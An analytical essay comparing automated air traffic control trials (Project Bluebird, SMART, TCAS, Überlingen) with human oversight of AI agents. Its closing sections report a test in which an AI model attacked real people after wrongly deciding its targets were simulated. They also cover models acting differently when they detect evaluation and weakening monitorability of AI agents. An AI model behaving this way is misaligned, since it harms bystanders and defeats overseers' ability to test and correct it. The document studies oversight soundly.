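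A simulator trial with 100 planted failures can give a rough estimate of how often controllers miss a failure, if they miss about one in 10. But real controllers rarely see a failure, and if they missed half of them, the accident rate would be five times as high and well over the limit. The model avoids the need for 194 million hours of testing, but weaknesses in the trial still make its estimate of the accident rate less reliable.

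Fast-time simulation can provide more flight hours because it runs without people and so can go faster than real time. Bluebird's twin runs the whole London area at about 10 times real speed, a single sector at about 50 times and the simplest exercises at up to 200 times. If the London simulation held 100 aircraft, 100 computers running it could produce 194 million flight hours in less than three months. However, the simulation could reveal only accidents that the model allows for. Pepper and colleagues write that researchers still have to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand, and that the model does not yet use an aircraft's live radar track to learn how that aircraft is performing.

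In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out what evidence would show that the twin is realistic enough for its intended uses. They do not yet claim that the twin meets that standard, and they deliberately leave safety for later. Pepper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether developers should assess a twin and the AI systems it trains separately or together, since problems might arise only when the two interact.

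In shadow running, a new system receives live data but nobody acts on its instructions. This tests it against real weather, late flights and missing information without endangering anyone. In a staged introduction, controllers then start using the system for advice or in quiet periods, and the service extends its use only if warning signs such as alarms and losses of separation stay rare. In 2023, for example, controllers tried out an experimental system that ran alongside the operational one and gave advice on continuous descents for real traffic.

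### Marking software like a trainee

Project Bluebird has tried to learn more from a short simulation by asking instructors to judge how the software controls traffic. Carvell and colleagues argue that academic research has often simplified the controller's job to suit a particular technique. They instead adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives new trainees, which follows the British regulator's requirements. The course uses a fictional sector called Medway and about 30 practice exercises.

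The exam has three half-hour exercises that developers do not see beforehand. An instructor watches each run, marks safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and gives written reasons. A separate assessor then reads these reports and decides whether the software is satisfactory in each area. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the exam is easier in some ways than the one trainees take.

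To test whether instructors agree, the researchers had at least seven of them independently mark each of 19 runs, some controlled by software and some by human trainees. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, a measure of agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both equal 1 when everyone ranks the runs in the same order. With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies an average correlation of about 0.58, so the second figure adds little independent evidence. Agreement was clearly better than chance and no worse for software than for people, but it was moderate, so there is good reason not to rely on one instructor's marks.

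The project tested two AI agents, programs that choose and issue clearances themselves. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of safe flight paths.

The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory in each area.

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
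| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After the January exam, Hawk's developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and to give more priority to reaching the agreed altitude before leaving the sector. Some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the developers had probably already received detailed feedback on the ones Hawk faced in August.

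Both agents failed on safety even though neither lost separation. In comments on Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. In the earlier example, an agent might let the eastbound airliner climb straight to 37,000 feet because it predicts that the northbound flight will have passed by then. Even if the two aircraft never come too close, this clearance breaks the principle NATS teaches its recruits, because a slow crew or an unexpected wind could have made the prediction wrong.

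These comments are much more informative than the absence of losses of separation. Three half-hour runs total only 1.5 sector-hours, so by the rule of three, an agent with no losses could still have a true rate as high as two per hour. An expert may recognise a risky clearance even when it doesn't lead to a loss.

In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, the project's lead researcher at NATS, gave a more favourable explanation for one agent's failure in the first exam. He said that the agent's underlying design was solid and that the team had limited how far ahead it could plan so that it could keep up in real time. He may be right, but this is the developer's own explanation, and only a new exam without that limit could test it. Carvell and colleagues report a second exam only for Hawk.

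### The shadow trial planned for 2026

Before the exams, an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the recorded traffic above. The Turing Institute described the results as promising. For 2026, the team planned to give an agent live data through a one-way connection and compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

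Even that would be partly a simulation. If the agent turned an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the real flight would carry on and the twin would have to simulate the path after the turn. The trial could test the agent against real traffic as it entered the sector, but not against real crews responding to its instructions.

The partners appear to have published no results from the shadow trial as of early December 2026. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) announced two awards for the project but no trial results.

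The newest published findings come from simulated traffic. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon and comment aloud. The screen marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account and showed Falcon's plans. The controllers found this useful for diagnosing mistakes. For instance, they thought Hawk was too cautious about an aircraft that was catching up with another at 12 knots and would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. Falcon's plans covered many aircraft at once and were harder to follow.

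The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and one described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to act early. So understanding an agent's decisions sometimes reduced their trust in it, as it should when the decisions are poor. But the controllers were only observing, so the study can't show whether they would have caught the same mistakes while responsible for a busy sector.

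## Why do the tools in service still only advise?

Hawk and Falcon have only directed simulated aircraft. As of 2026, no known conflict tool in American or European en-route centres sends separation clearances to real aircraft by itself. Some of the reasons concern safety and would justify keeping it that way for now. Others only explain why nobody has gone further, and new laws, money or equipment could remove them.

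American controllers use ERAM, which runs at all 20 en-route centres in the contiguous United States and will reach Honolulu and Anchorage from 2027. The FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)* lists better conflict detection and decision-making among the system's benefits, but controllers still make the decisions. Maastricht's software goes slightly further by marking altitudes and headings that would cause a loss of separation. Eurocontrol would let the software's planned successor, ARGOS, act alone only in limited conditions, such as at night.

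These tools have no separation authority, so their legal position is simple. The controller must evaluate each alert and may be held responsible for the result, whether they ignored a good warning or followed a bad suggestion.

### SMART plans the traffic

The newest American tool, SMART, uses AI to find what the FAA calls "conflicts" before they occur. In the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, these are mostly clashes between airline schedules, weather and the capacity of airports and airspace, not pairs of aircraft about to come too close. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News that the software might spot such a problem 45 days ahead and move some flights slightly.

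SMART plans traffic flow and does not separate aircraft. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyse about 200 streams of data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. A poor plan could still make a sector harder to work, because a new route changes which other aircraft a flight will meet. The controller still has to find and resolve the resulting conflicts in the usual way.

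The government has promised that this division will last. Duffy told CBS News that he would not replace a controller and have AI manage the airspace, saying "hell no, that's not gonna happen". In September he told an industry dinner that AI would give controllers information and be "a slow roll into the airspace", according to Ryan's *Duffy* (2026). Two of the three companies that competed for the project told E&E News that the project would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions, and the third, Palantir, declined to comment (*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*).

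The rollout has been fairly quick so far. The FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence in June 2026, began using SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September, and announced its extension to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. Lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period, which would have lasted until 20 December if it began at the launch. The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in those 50 days, or fewer than four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency, not safety.

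Critics object mainly to how the FAA introduced the tool. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that major airlines were involved, but the controllers' union, NATCA, said it had no part in the design, testing or implementation. Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics think the $875 million effort leaves the bigger problems of air traffic control unsolved.

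On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* lists their questions, including whether the FAA completed a signed safety risk document and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. Graham's (2026) *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* reports that a week earlier, one signatory, Representative Don Beyer, had said a talk with the FAA's administrator eased some of his worries. The FAA replied that it was still testing the system and training employees. It did not address the questions about testing and training in its November announcement.

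The lawmakers also asked whether a controller can override a suggestion that the facility's managers have already accepted. The question is worth asking even about a planning tool, because the promise that people stay in charge doesn't establish which person makes the final decision, or whether that person is the one talking to the pilots.

### A machine that outranks the controller

Airliners already carry one computer whose instructions take priority over the controller's. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon the aircraft will meet. At cruising altitude, it typically warns the crew a little under 50 seconds before that point and, about 15 seconds later, instructs them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to give instructions in opposite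 directions.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled by the Zurich centre. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on the radar display. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute before the aircraft collided.

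| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported by radio that it was descending on TCAS |

Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's crew had received opposite instructions from TCAS and the controller, and followed the controller's. The controller did not know that TCAS had given any instruction, because the ground system did not display TCAS instructions.

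The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed TCAS, with the Tupolev climbing and the Boeing descending, or if both had followed the controller, with the Tupolev descending and the Boeing staying level. The investigators blamed the controller's late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS, but they also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual gave more weight to the controller's instructions than to TCAS.

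In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller. Under the FAA's order to controllers, once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must not issue a contrary instruction and is not responsible for standard separation between that aircraft and others until the manoeuvre is over.

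Engineers used AI methods to develop the decision logic of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, and like TCAS it can take authority from the controller in critical moments. Bianco, an air traffic control correspondent, argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that its approval has settled the debate about AI and authority. The approval shows that regulators are willing to rank a machine above a controller in those moments, but it doesn't follow that they should do the same for routine separation.

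TCAS has a much narrower job. It acts in the last minute, when a discussion would take too long, and orders only vertical manoeuvres. It doesn't have to account for the route, the next sector or an efficient way back. It gives many false instructions, but each usually leads to just a short climb or descent. James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American, in *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, that TCAS is safe but rigid, and tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together. A separation computer would choose among many manoeuvres several minutes ahead, and each unnecessary one could create work for other controllers.

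### Reasons that would justify stopping at advice

The trials give one good reason for caution, which is that a controller could not safely take over twice today's traffic all at once if the software failed. But this is as much a reason to limit traffic as to limit the software's authority. A controller might well be able to take over a quiet night sector with eight aircraft, even if a computer had been sending the clearances.

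The 1998 National Research Council panel, chaired by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, similarly based the level of automation on risk. It favoured high automation for gathering and presenting information, and accepted it for decisions where uncertainty and risk were low. Where they were higher, it recommended that software do no more than suggest a preferred option. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to design the system so that people stayed vigilant, followed the situation and kept their skills and teamwork, and show how people would recover from a failure.

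The panel therefore set conditions for software that acts, rather than ruling it out. It wrote before NASA tested a ground computer that resolved conflicts, so it had little direct evidence about such systems. NASA's later results suggest that controllers can supervise a working computer for short periods. The trials largely leave unanswered the panel's concerns about whether controllers would keep their skills over the years and could recover from a complete failure.

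Professional bodies have taken a firmer position. In *Automation in the field of Air Traffic Management* (2015), Airbus joined European controllers' unions (ATCEUC), European pilots (ECA) and the international controllers' federation (IFATCA) in writing that the human decision must "always take primacy over a system, independent of the automation level", especially when people are recovering from a failure.

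They present this as a principle and cite no experiment for it. It is also hard to reconcile with TCAS, which takes priority over a controller's decision, although a pilot normally carries out its instructions. The same white paper contains more practical advice drawn from cockpit automation, which advanced when software was reliable enough for its task, engineers knew how good its data was, and crews had suitable procedures and training. A developer can test a separation tool against those three requirements.

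Today's software often lacks the data to predict aircraft paths accurately. Late or missed detection of conflicts contributed to most of the losses of separation in NASA's three-hour runs, and climbing and descending aircraft were the hardest to predict. A controller can allow for a doubtful prediction by adding space or waiting, but a computer that acts on it may send the wrong aircraft in the wrong direction. The white paper's contributors hoped that aircraft would soon transmit their own predicted paths to ground systems, which would reduce prediction errors.

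Prediction errors are a strong reason to keep a person deciding about climbs and descents, but a weaker one when two aircraft are cruising level on known routes. A system limited to level flights would therefore be easier to justify, but it would save less work at Maastricht, where most flights climb or descend.

A tool that only advises is also much easier to certify than one that acts, because its developer can count the controller as a safeguard against bad advice. In the invented risk model above, removing the controller's check would make the accident rate ten times as high. To offset that, the software could miss only one conflict in 10,000, instead of one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need a test of 30,000 conflicts without a miss to support the lower miss rate, instead of 3,000.

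Software that acts can also cause harm when there was no conflict, by sending an unneeded clearance. The developer has to show that this is rare too. Machine learning makes that harder to show because "you can't show all possibilities", as Markus Klopf of the supplier Frequentis says in CANSO's *Searching for human-machine teaming best practices*. EASA's initial limits on machine learning in the most critical software reflect the same difficulty. Klopf considers full automation technically possible but says the industry has not settled where the safety limits should be. His company sells control-room systems, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

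It is reasonable to require more evidence for a system that acts than for one that advises, because an acting system removes the controller's check. Advisory tools need less evidence only because the controller is assumed to catch most of their mistakes. If controllers stop checking, as some participants did in experiments with rare failures, the case for certifying these tools on less evidence is weaker.

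### Reasons that only explain it

Fear of liability gives everyone involved a motive to keep a licensed person making the decision. Courts have punished both controllers and their managers. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted three managers and one other employee of Skyguide, the air traffic service responsible for the Zurich centre, over the Überlingen collision. In 2010 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two controllers over a near miss in 2001. A controller had confused two flights, and one crew had followed the controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

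If software made the decision, the air traffic service and the supplier would probably bear more of the blame. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, so a supplier might reasonably prefer to sell a tool that only makes suggestions. That protects the supplier, but passengers benefit only if the controller really checks the suggestions.

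Lawmakers and regulators could also remove much of the uncertainty about liability, as they did for TCAS by stating whose instruction has priority and when the controller's responsibility stops and resumes. They may not always need new powers to do this. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses commercial aviation to show how policymakers could find existing legal powers that apply to AI. Unclear liability is therefore a good reason to write the rules before giving a computer separation authority, but not to withhold that authority permanently.

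A more physical obstacle is that some aircraft lack data link, so a computer can't send them text clearances. Mixing equipped and unequipped aircraft also added to controllers' work in NASA's trials. But since 2020, European rules have required data link on most aircraft flying above 28,500 feet, and European tools still only advise. Missing equipment can explain why automation couldn't cover every flight, but it doesn't explain why the tools only advise for equipped aircraft too.

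There is little evidence that controllers' unions have kept the tools advisory. Two controllers' bodies signed the 2015 white paper, which called for more automation, including better conflict detection, instant testing of possible clearances and less routine work such as frequency changes. In America the FAA introduced SMART without NATCA's involvement, so the union evidently had no veto over that tool. NATCA publicly demands influence. Its president, Nick Daniels, said in July that the people who operate and maintain the system "must have a seat at the table" (NATCA, 2026).

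A union might fight harder against a computer that sent clearances, because more jobs would be at stake. Its members also know things that a developer needs to know. De Rooij's controllers, for example, knew the agreements on Amsterdam arrivals that the machine had not followed. Controllers' objections can be both self-interested and correct, so it makes sense to test them.

Slow procurement accounts for some of the delay. The white paper describes European control units as each having their own local ground systems, so a tool that succeeds in one centre doesn't simply transfer to the next. Ryan reports that the first phase of American modernisation will cost about $16 billion, of which Congress has provided $12.5 billion, and much of the work is replacing old radars, radios and voice switches. AERA depended on a computer replacement project that collapsed, and later American projects also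 ran late.

The FAA can move faster. It took SMART from contract to first use in about three months, partly because no aircraft's separation depends on SMART from minute to minute. Some of the delay that looks like slow purchasing is therefore the time it takes to make software safe enough to act. Better management would shorten the rest of the delay, but it would not by itself show that such a system was safe.

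### The case against stopping at advice

Keeping a person in the decision also takes up the controller's time, and more of it as traffic grows. Suppose a sector with 18 aircraft produces 20 conflicts an hour, and the controller needs 30 seconds to check and approve the computer's solution to each. That takes 10 minutes of the hour. If the traffic doubles to 36 aircraft and conflicts rise in line with the number of possible pairs, there will be about 82 conflicts, and checking them will take 41 minutes. The controller still has to talk to crews, accept new flights and hand others over, so the time needed for approvals limits how much traffic the sector can handle, however good the advice is.

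The controller could save time by checking suggestions less carefully, but approval would then be a weaker safeguard. A controller who accepts every suggestion at a glance is still legally responsible for each one, and each acceptance is recorded as a human decision. In practice the computer is then close to acting by itself, though its developer never had to prove that it could do so safely.

Advice can make controllers less attentive even when they make every decision. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people who had only highlighting to help them seem to have relied on it too heavily, although they resolved every conflict themselves. An advisory tool can therefore have some of the drawbacks of an automatic one while giving controllers less relief.

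These objections are much stronger for a future with twice the traffic than for the tools in service now. A controller with ERAM still chooses and issues each solution, which keeps them familiar with the traffic and maintains their skills. At traffic levels they can handle by hand, giving up that involvement would save a modest amount of work but add a risk that nobody has yet measured well.

If traffic grows beyond what a person can approve, the history of TCAS suggests that giving the computer limited authority would be better than adding more advice. A centre could let the computer resolve a narrow class of conflicts, such as those between level flights with data link, and state in advance whose instruction counts and when authority returns to the controller. The controller would also need to see at once that the computer had acted. At Überlingen, the controller repeated an instruction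 to descend seven seconds after TCAS had ordered a climb, without knowing that TCAS had given any order.

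## What do these trials suggest about human oversight of advanced AI?

Writers on AI oversight already draw on aviation, and the air traffic trials support several of their warnings. The trials are most useful as evidence about human supervisors, because someone checking reliable software is likely to have similar difficulties whether it directs aircraft or writes code. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks largely by itself, is safe. An agent can make many more kinds of mistake than a program that resolves conflicts between aircraft, and it may detect that someone is testing it.

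### Who draws the comparison

Lawmakers often add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and argues that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine as one system. In NASA's three-hour runs in 2010, for example, a supervisor could do little to make up for software that predicted climbs and descents badly, because late detection left almost no time to help. Meg Leta Jones, another legal scholar, argues that policymakers should recognise, as systems engineers did decades earlier, that people and machines depend on each other.

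Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because they think it often makes a system sound safe while obscuring who controls what, much as greenwashing makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. The phrase blurs the difference between receiving information and having control. In the earlier example, a supplier could say a controller was in the loop whether the controller just saw a message that the computer had stopped the eastbound airliner's climb at 34,000 feet or had to approve that clearance before it went out.

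Wilson and colleagues prefer to ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. These are better questions, but levels of automation don't answer all of them. For example, a level that lets the controller override the system doesn't specify how long they have to do so.

Aviation can also make oversight look easier than it is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies a general framework for oversight to four fields, including air traffic control, where it describes infeasible oversight as "almost unheard of". Many air traffic services have a basic backup that lets every aircraft land safely if the main systems become unusable. This backup is reassuring at today's traffic levels, which controllers already manage themselves, but would be less so if traffic doubled.

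### What carries over

Having the right to overrule a machine doesn't ensure that a person can do so in time. In NASA's 2012 trial, controllers had at most two minutes to block a new route, about as long as the delay Metzger and Parasuraman found when controllers only watched heavy traffic. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that people can intervene only if they understand that they need to and have the means to do it. Anyone deploying an AI agent could measure how long a supervisor takes to notice a mistake, understand it and act, then compare that with how soon the mistake takes effect. A supervisor has time to check a payment if the agent waits for approval before making it, but not if the agent only reports it afterwards.

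The number of cases assigned to each supervisor should depend on how many that person can recover when something goes wrong. Controllers in the most automated stage of NASA's trial found twice the traffic easy to supervise, but their low workload ratings were no evidence that they could have managed that traffic by hand.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, many AI agents can stop without causing harm. If a supervisor can safely pause every agent, the number they can oversee is limited by the time needed to check the agents' work. Suppose each agent asks for approval 12 times an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Ten agents would then fill the supervisor's whole hour. A company that gave one person 40 agents would leave 7.5 seconds for each check. For agents that can't safely stop, such as one balancing a power grid, the limit would also depend on the supervisor's ability to take over.

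Responsibility should move with authority. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot and cruise control, reports that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as automation took over more of what people did. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating supervisors, because oversight often fails for reasons outside their control. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability away from the person in the loop.

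NASA's 2012 rule on accountability did part of this for conflicts the software missed. But when supervisors aren't required to look for a type of mistake, the developer needs another safeguard against it, and someone else must be accountable for the result.

Organisations should also test oversight with planted mistakes, because a record of approvals doesn't show whether anyone checked. Catching all of 30 planted mistakes is some evidence that a supervisor is checking, although by the rule of three they might still miss up to one in ten. The miss rate may be even higher if the supervisor was expecting mistakes, so planted ones should be rare enough to come as a surprise.

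### How much of this is in Article 14?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It would cover a general AI agent only if the agent was intended for a high-risk use. The table compares the lessons from the trials with the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| Lesson from the trials | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves out |
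|---|---|---|
| Supervisors need time to act | They can override or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state | Whether they can do so before harm occurs |
| Caseload should depend on what a person can recover | Oversight is in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context | Any limit on cases per person |
| Responsibility should move with authority | Supervisors can understand, monitor and overrule the system | Who answers for a failure |
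| Planted failures should test oversight | Supervisors can remain aware that they may rely too much on the system | Any test of whether they catch mistakes |

The Article reflects the first lesson best. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a right to overrule the system would hardly meet that standard if it came too late. The Act also requires organisations to give supervisors enough training, authority and support, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. But the Article is much more specific about what supervisors must be able to do than about how to check that they can.

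The provision on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, seems the weakest. People can know about this tendency and still not notice when it affects them. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, for instance, the controllers who only monitored traffic didn't realise that their situation awareness had suffered.

The requirement for a "stop" button or similar procedure would also need care in air traffic control, because switching off the computer doesn't put the aircraft in a safe state. AERA's stored backup clearances would have come closer to doing that.

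Legislators can make oversight rules more specific. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A similar rule could set a maximum caseload or a minimum number of planted failures, although the right numbers would differ between uses.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Those who write the standards could use the extra time to include caseloads and planted failures, which would not require another change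 to the law.

Since July 2026, the European Commission has had to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but Article 14, on human oversight, still doesn't apply directly to air traffic tools.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Air traffic researchers agree on what counts as a serious error because loss of separation is defined in miles and feet, so a simulator can count every case. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supervisors of AI agents may need to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Recognising these depends on what the user wanted and allowed, and reviewers may disagree about that. Even in air traffic control, instructors agreed only moderately when they marked how well software and trainees controlled traffic.

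A separation computer also has few possible actions. It can change an aircraft's route, heading, altitude or speed, and NASA could set a numerical limit on each change. The AI agents that AISI describes can browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, so no short list of limits would cover all their possible actions.

An organisation can narrow the range of things an agent can do by restricting what it has access to. For safety-critical work, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends first limiting where, when and how people use AI, and only then adding a trained and well-supported supervisor. Gaube and colleagues think real-time supervision may not be feasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may also need guardrails before deployment. Europe's plan for confined automation follows similar reasoning.

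Air traffic services leave clearances to controllers, who hold licences and train for months before they handle real traffic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that much of the checking of commercial AI falls to ordinary users, because developers tell them to verify the answers and design agents to ask for their approval. Someone who uses an agent because they can't write code is poorly placed to judge whether the code it writes is safe.

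Perhaps the most important difference is that the conflict resolvers in the trials had no means of recognising a test and behaving differently in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a July 2026 incident in which an AI model under test tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

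Test awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, reviewers linked a choice the model made to signs that it treated the situation as a test. That doesn't prove the model behaved better because of the test, but cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Researchers testing a separation computer worry about whether simulated traffic resembles real traffic, while those testing an AI agent also have to ask whether it would behave the same way if it believed the situation was real.

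Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. NASA's team similarly had to decide how to treat the two losses of separation that it blamed on the simulation. In both cases, the artificial setting is a reason to investigate the failure but is not enough to dismiss it.

Supervising AI agents may also be getting harder. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. AISI then used its pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make models possible to monitor. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

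AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically monitor an advanced AI agent by having another one review its actions and reasoning text. A controller, by contrast, can check a separation computer against radar, which shows where the aircraft are regardless of what the computer predicted. An AI monitor could share some weaknesses with the agent it checks. If so, adding it would help less than its own success rate suggests, as with NASA's two layers of conflict software.

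### Does supervision matter less as systems improve?

Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a person should currently take part in decisions, but many expected that person to move into a looser overseeing role as confidence in the AI grew. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human".

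Wilson and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone did at least as well as the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better.

Human supervision can add more mistakes than it removes when a system is already reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a supervisor catches half of a system's mistakes but wrongly overrules 1 percent of its good decisions. If the system makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, supervision reduces the total to 590. If it makes only 100, the supervisor catches 50 but wrongly overrules 99 good decisions, which raises the total to 149. Aviation regulators accepted similar reasoning when they gave TCAS instructions priority over the controller's.

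But the calculation gives every mistake the same weight. If one of the 50 mistakes that the supervisor caught would have caused a collision, and the 99 spoiled decisions only delayed flights by a few minutes, the supervisor is well worth having. Taylor and colleagues argue separately that oversight becomes more important as AI agents gain autonomy, because developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. A more capable agent may make fewer ordinary mistakes and still do more damage when it pursues something its user didn't want.

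The two views are compatible if organisations reduce supervision one task at a time. TCAS gained its priority in a narrow job, with a clear measure of failure and a rule about whose instruction pilots follow. An AI agent could earn similar freedom in a task where people can define a serious error, count how often it happens and limit the damage. For open-ended work, a long run of good results is weaker evidence that the agent needs less supervision, particularly if it could tell which situations were tests.
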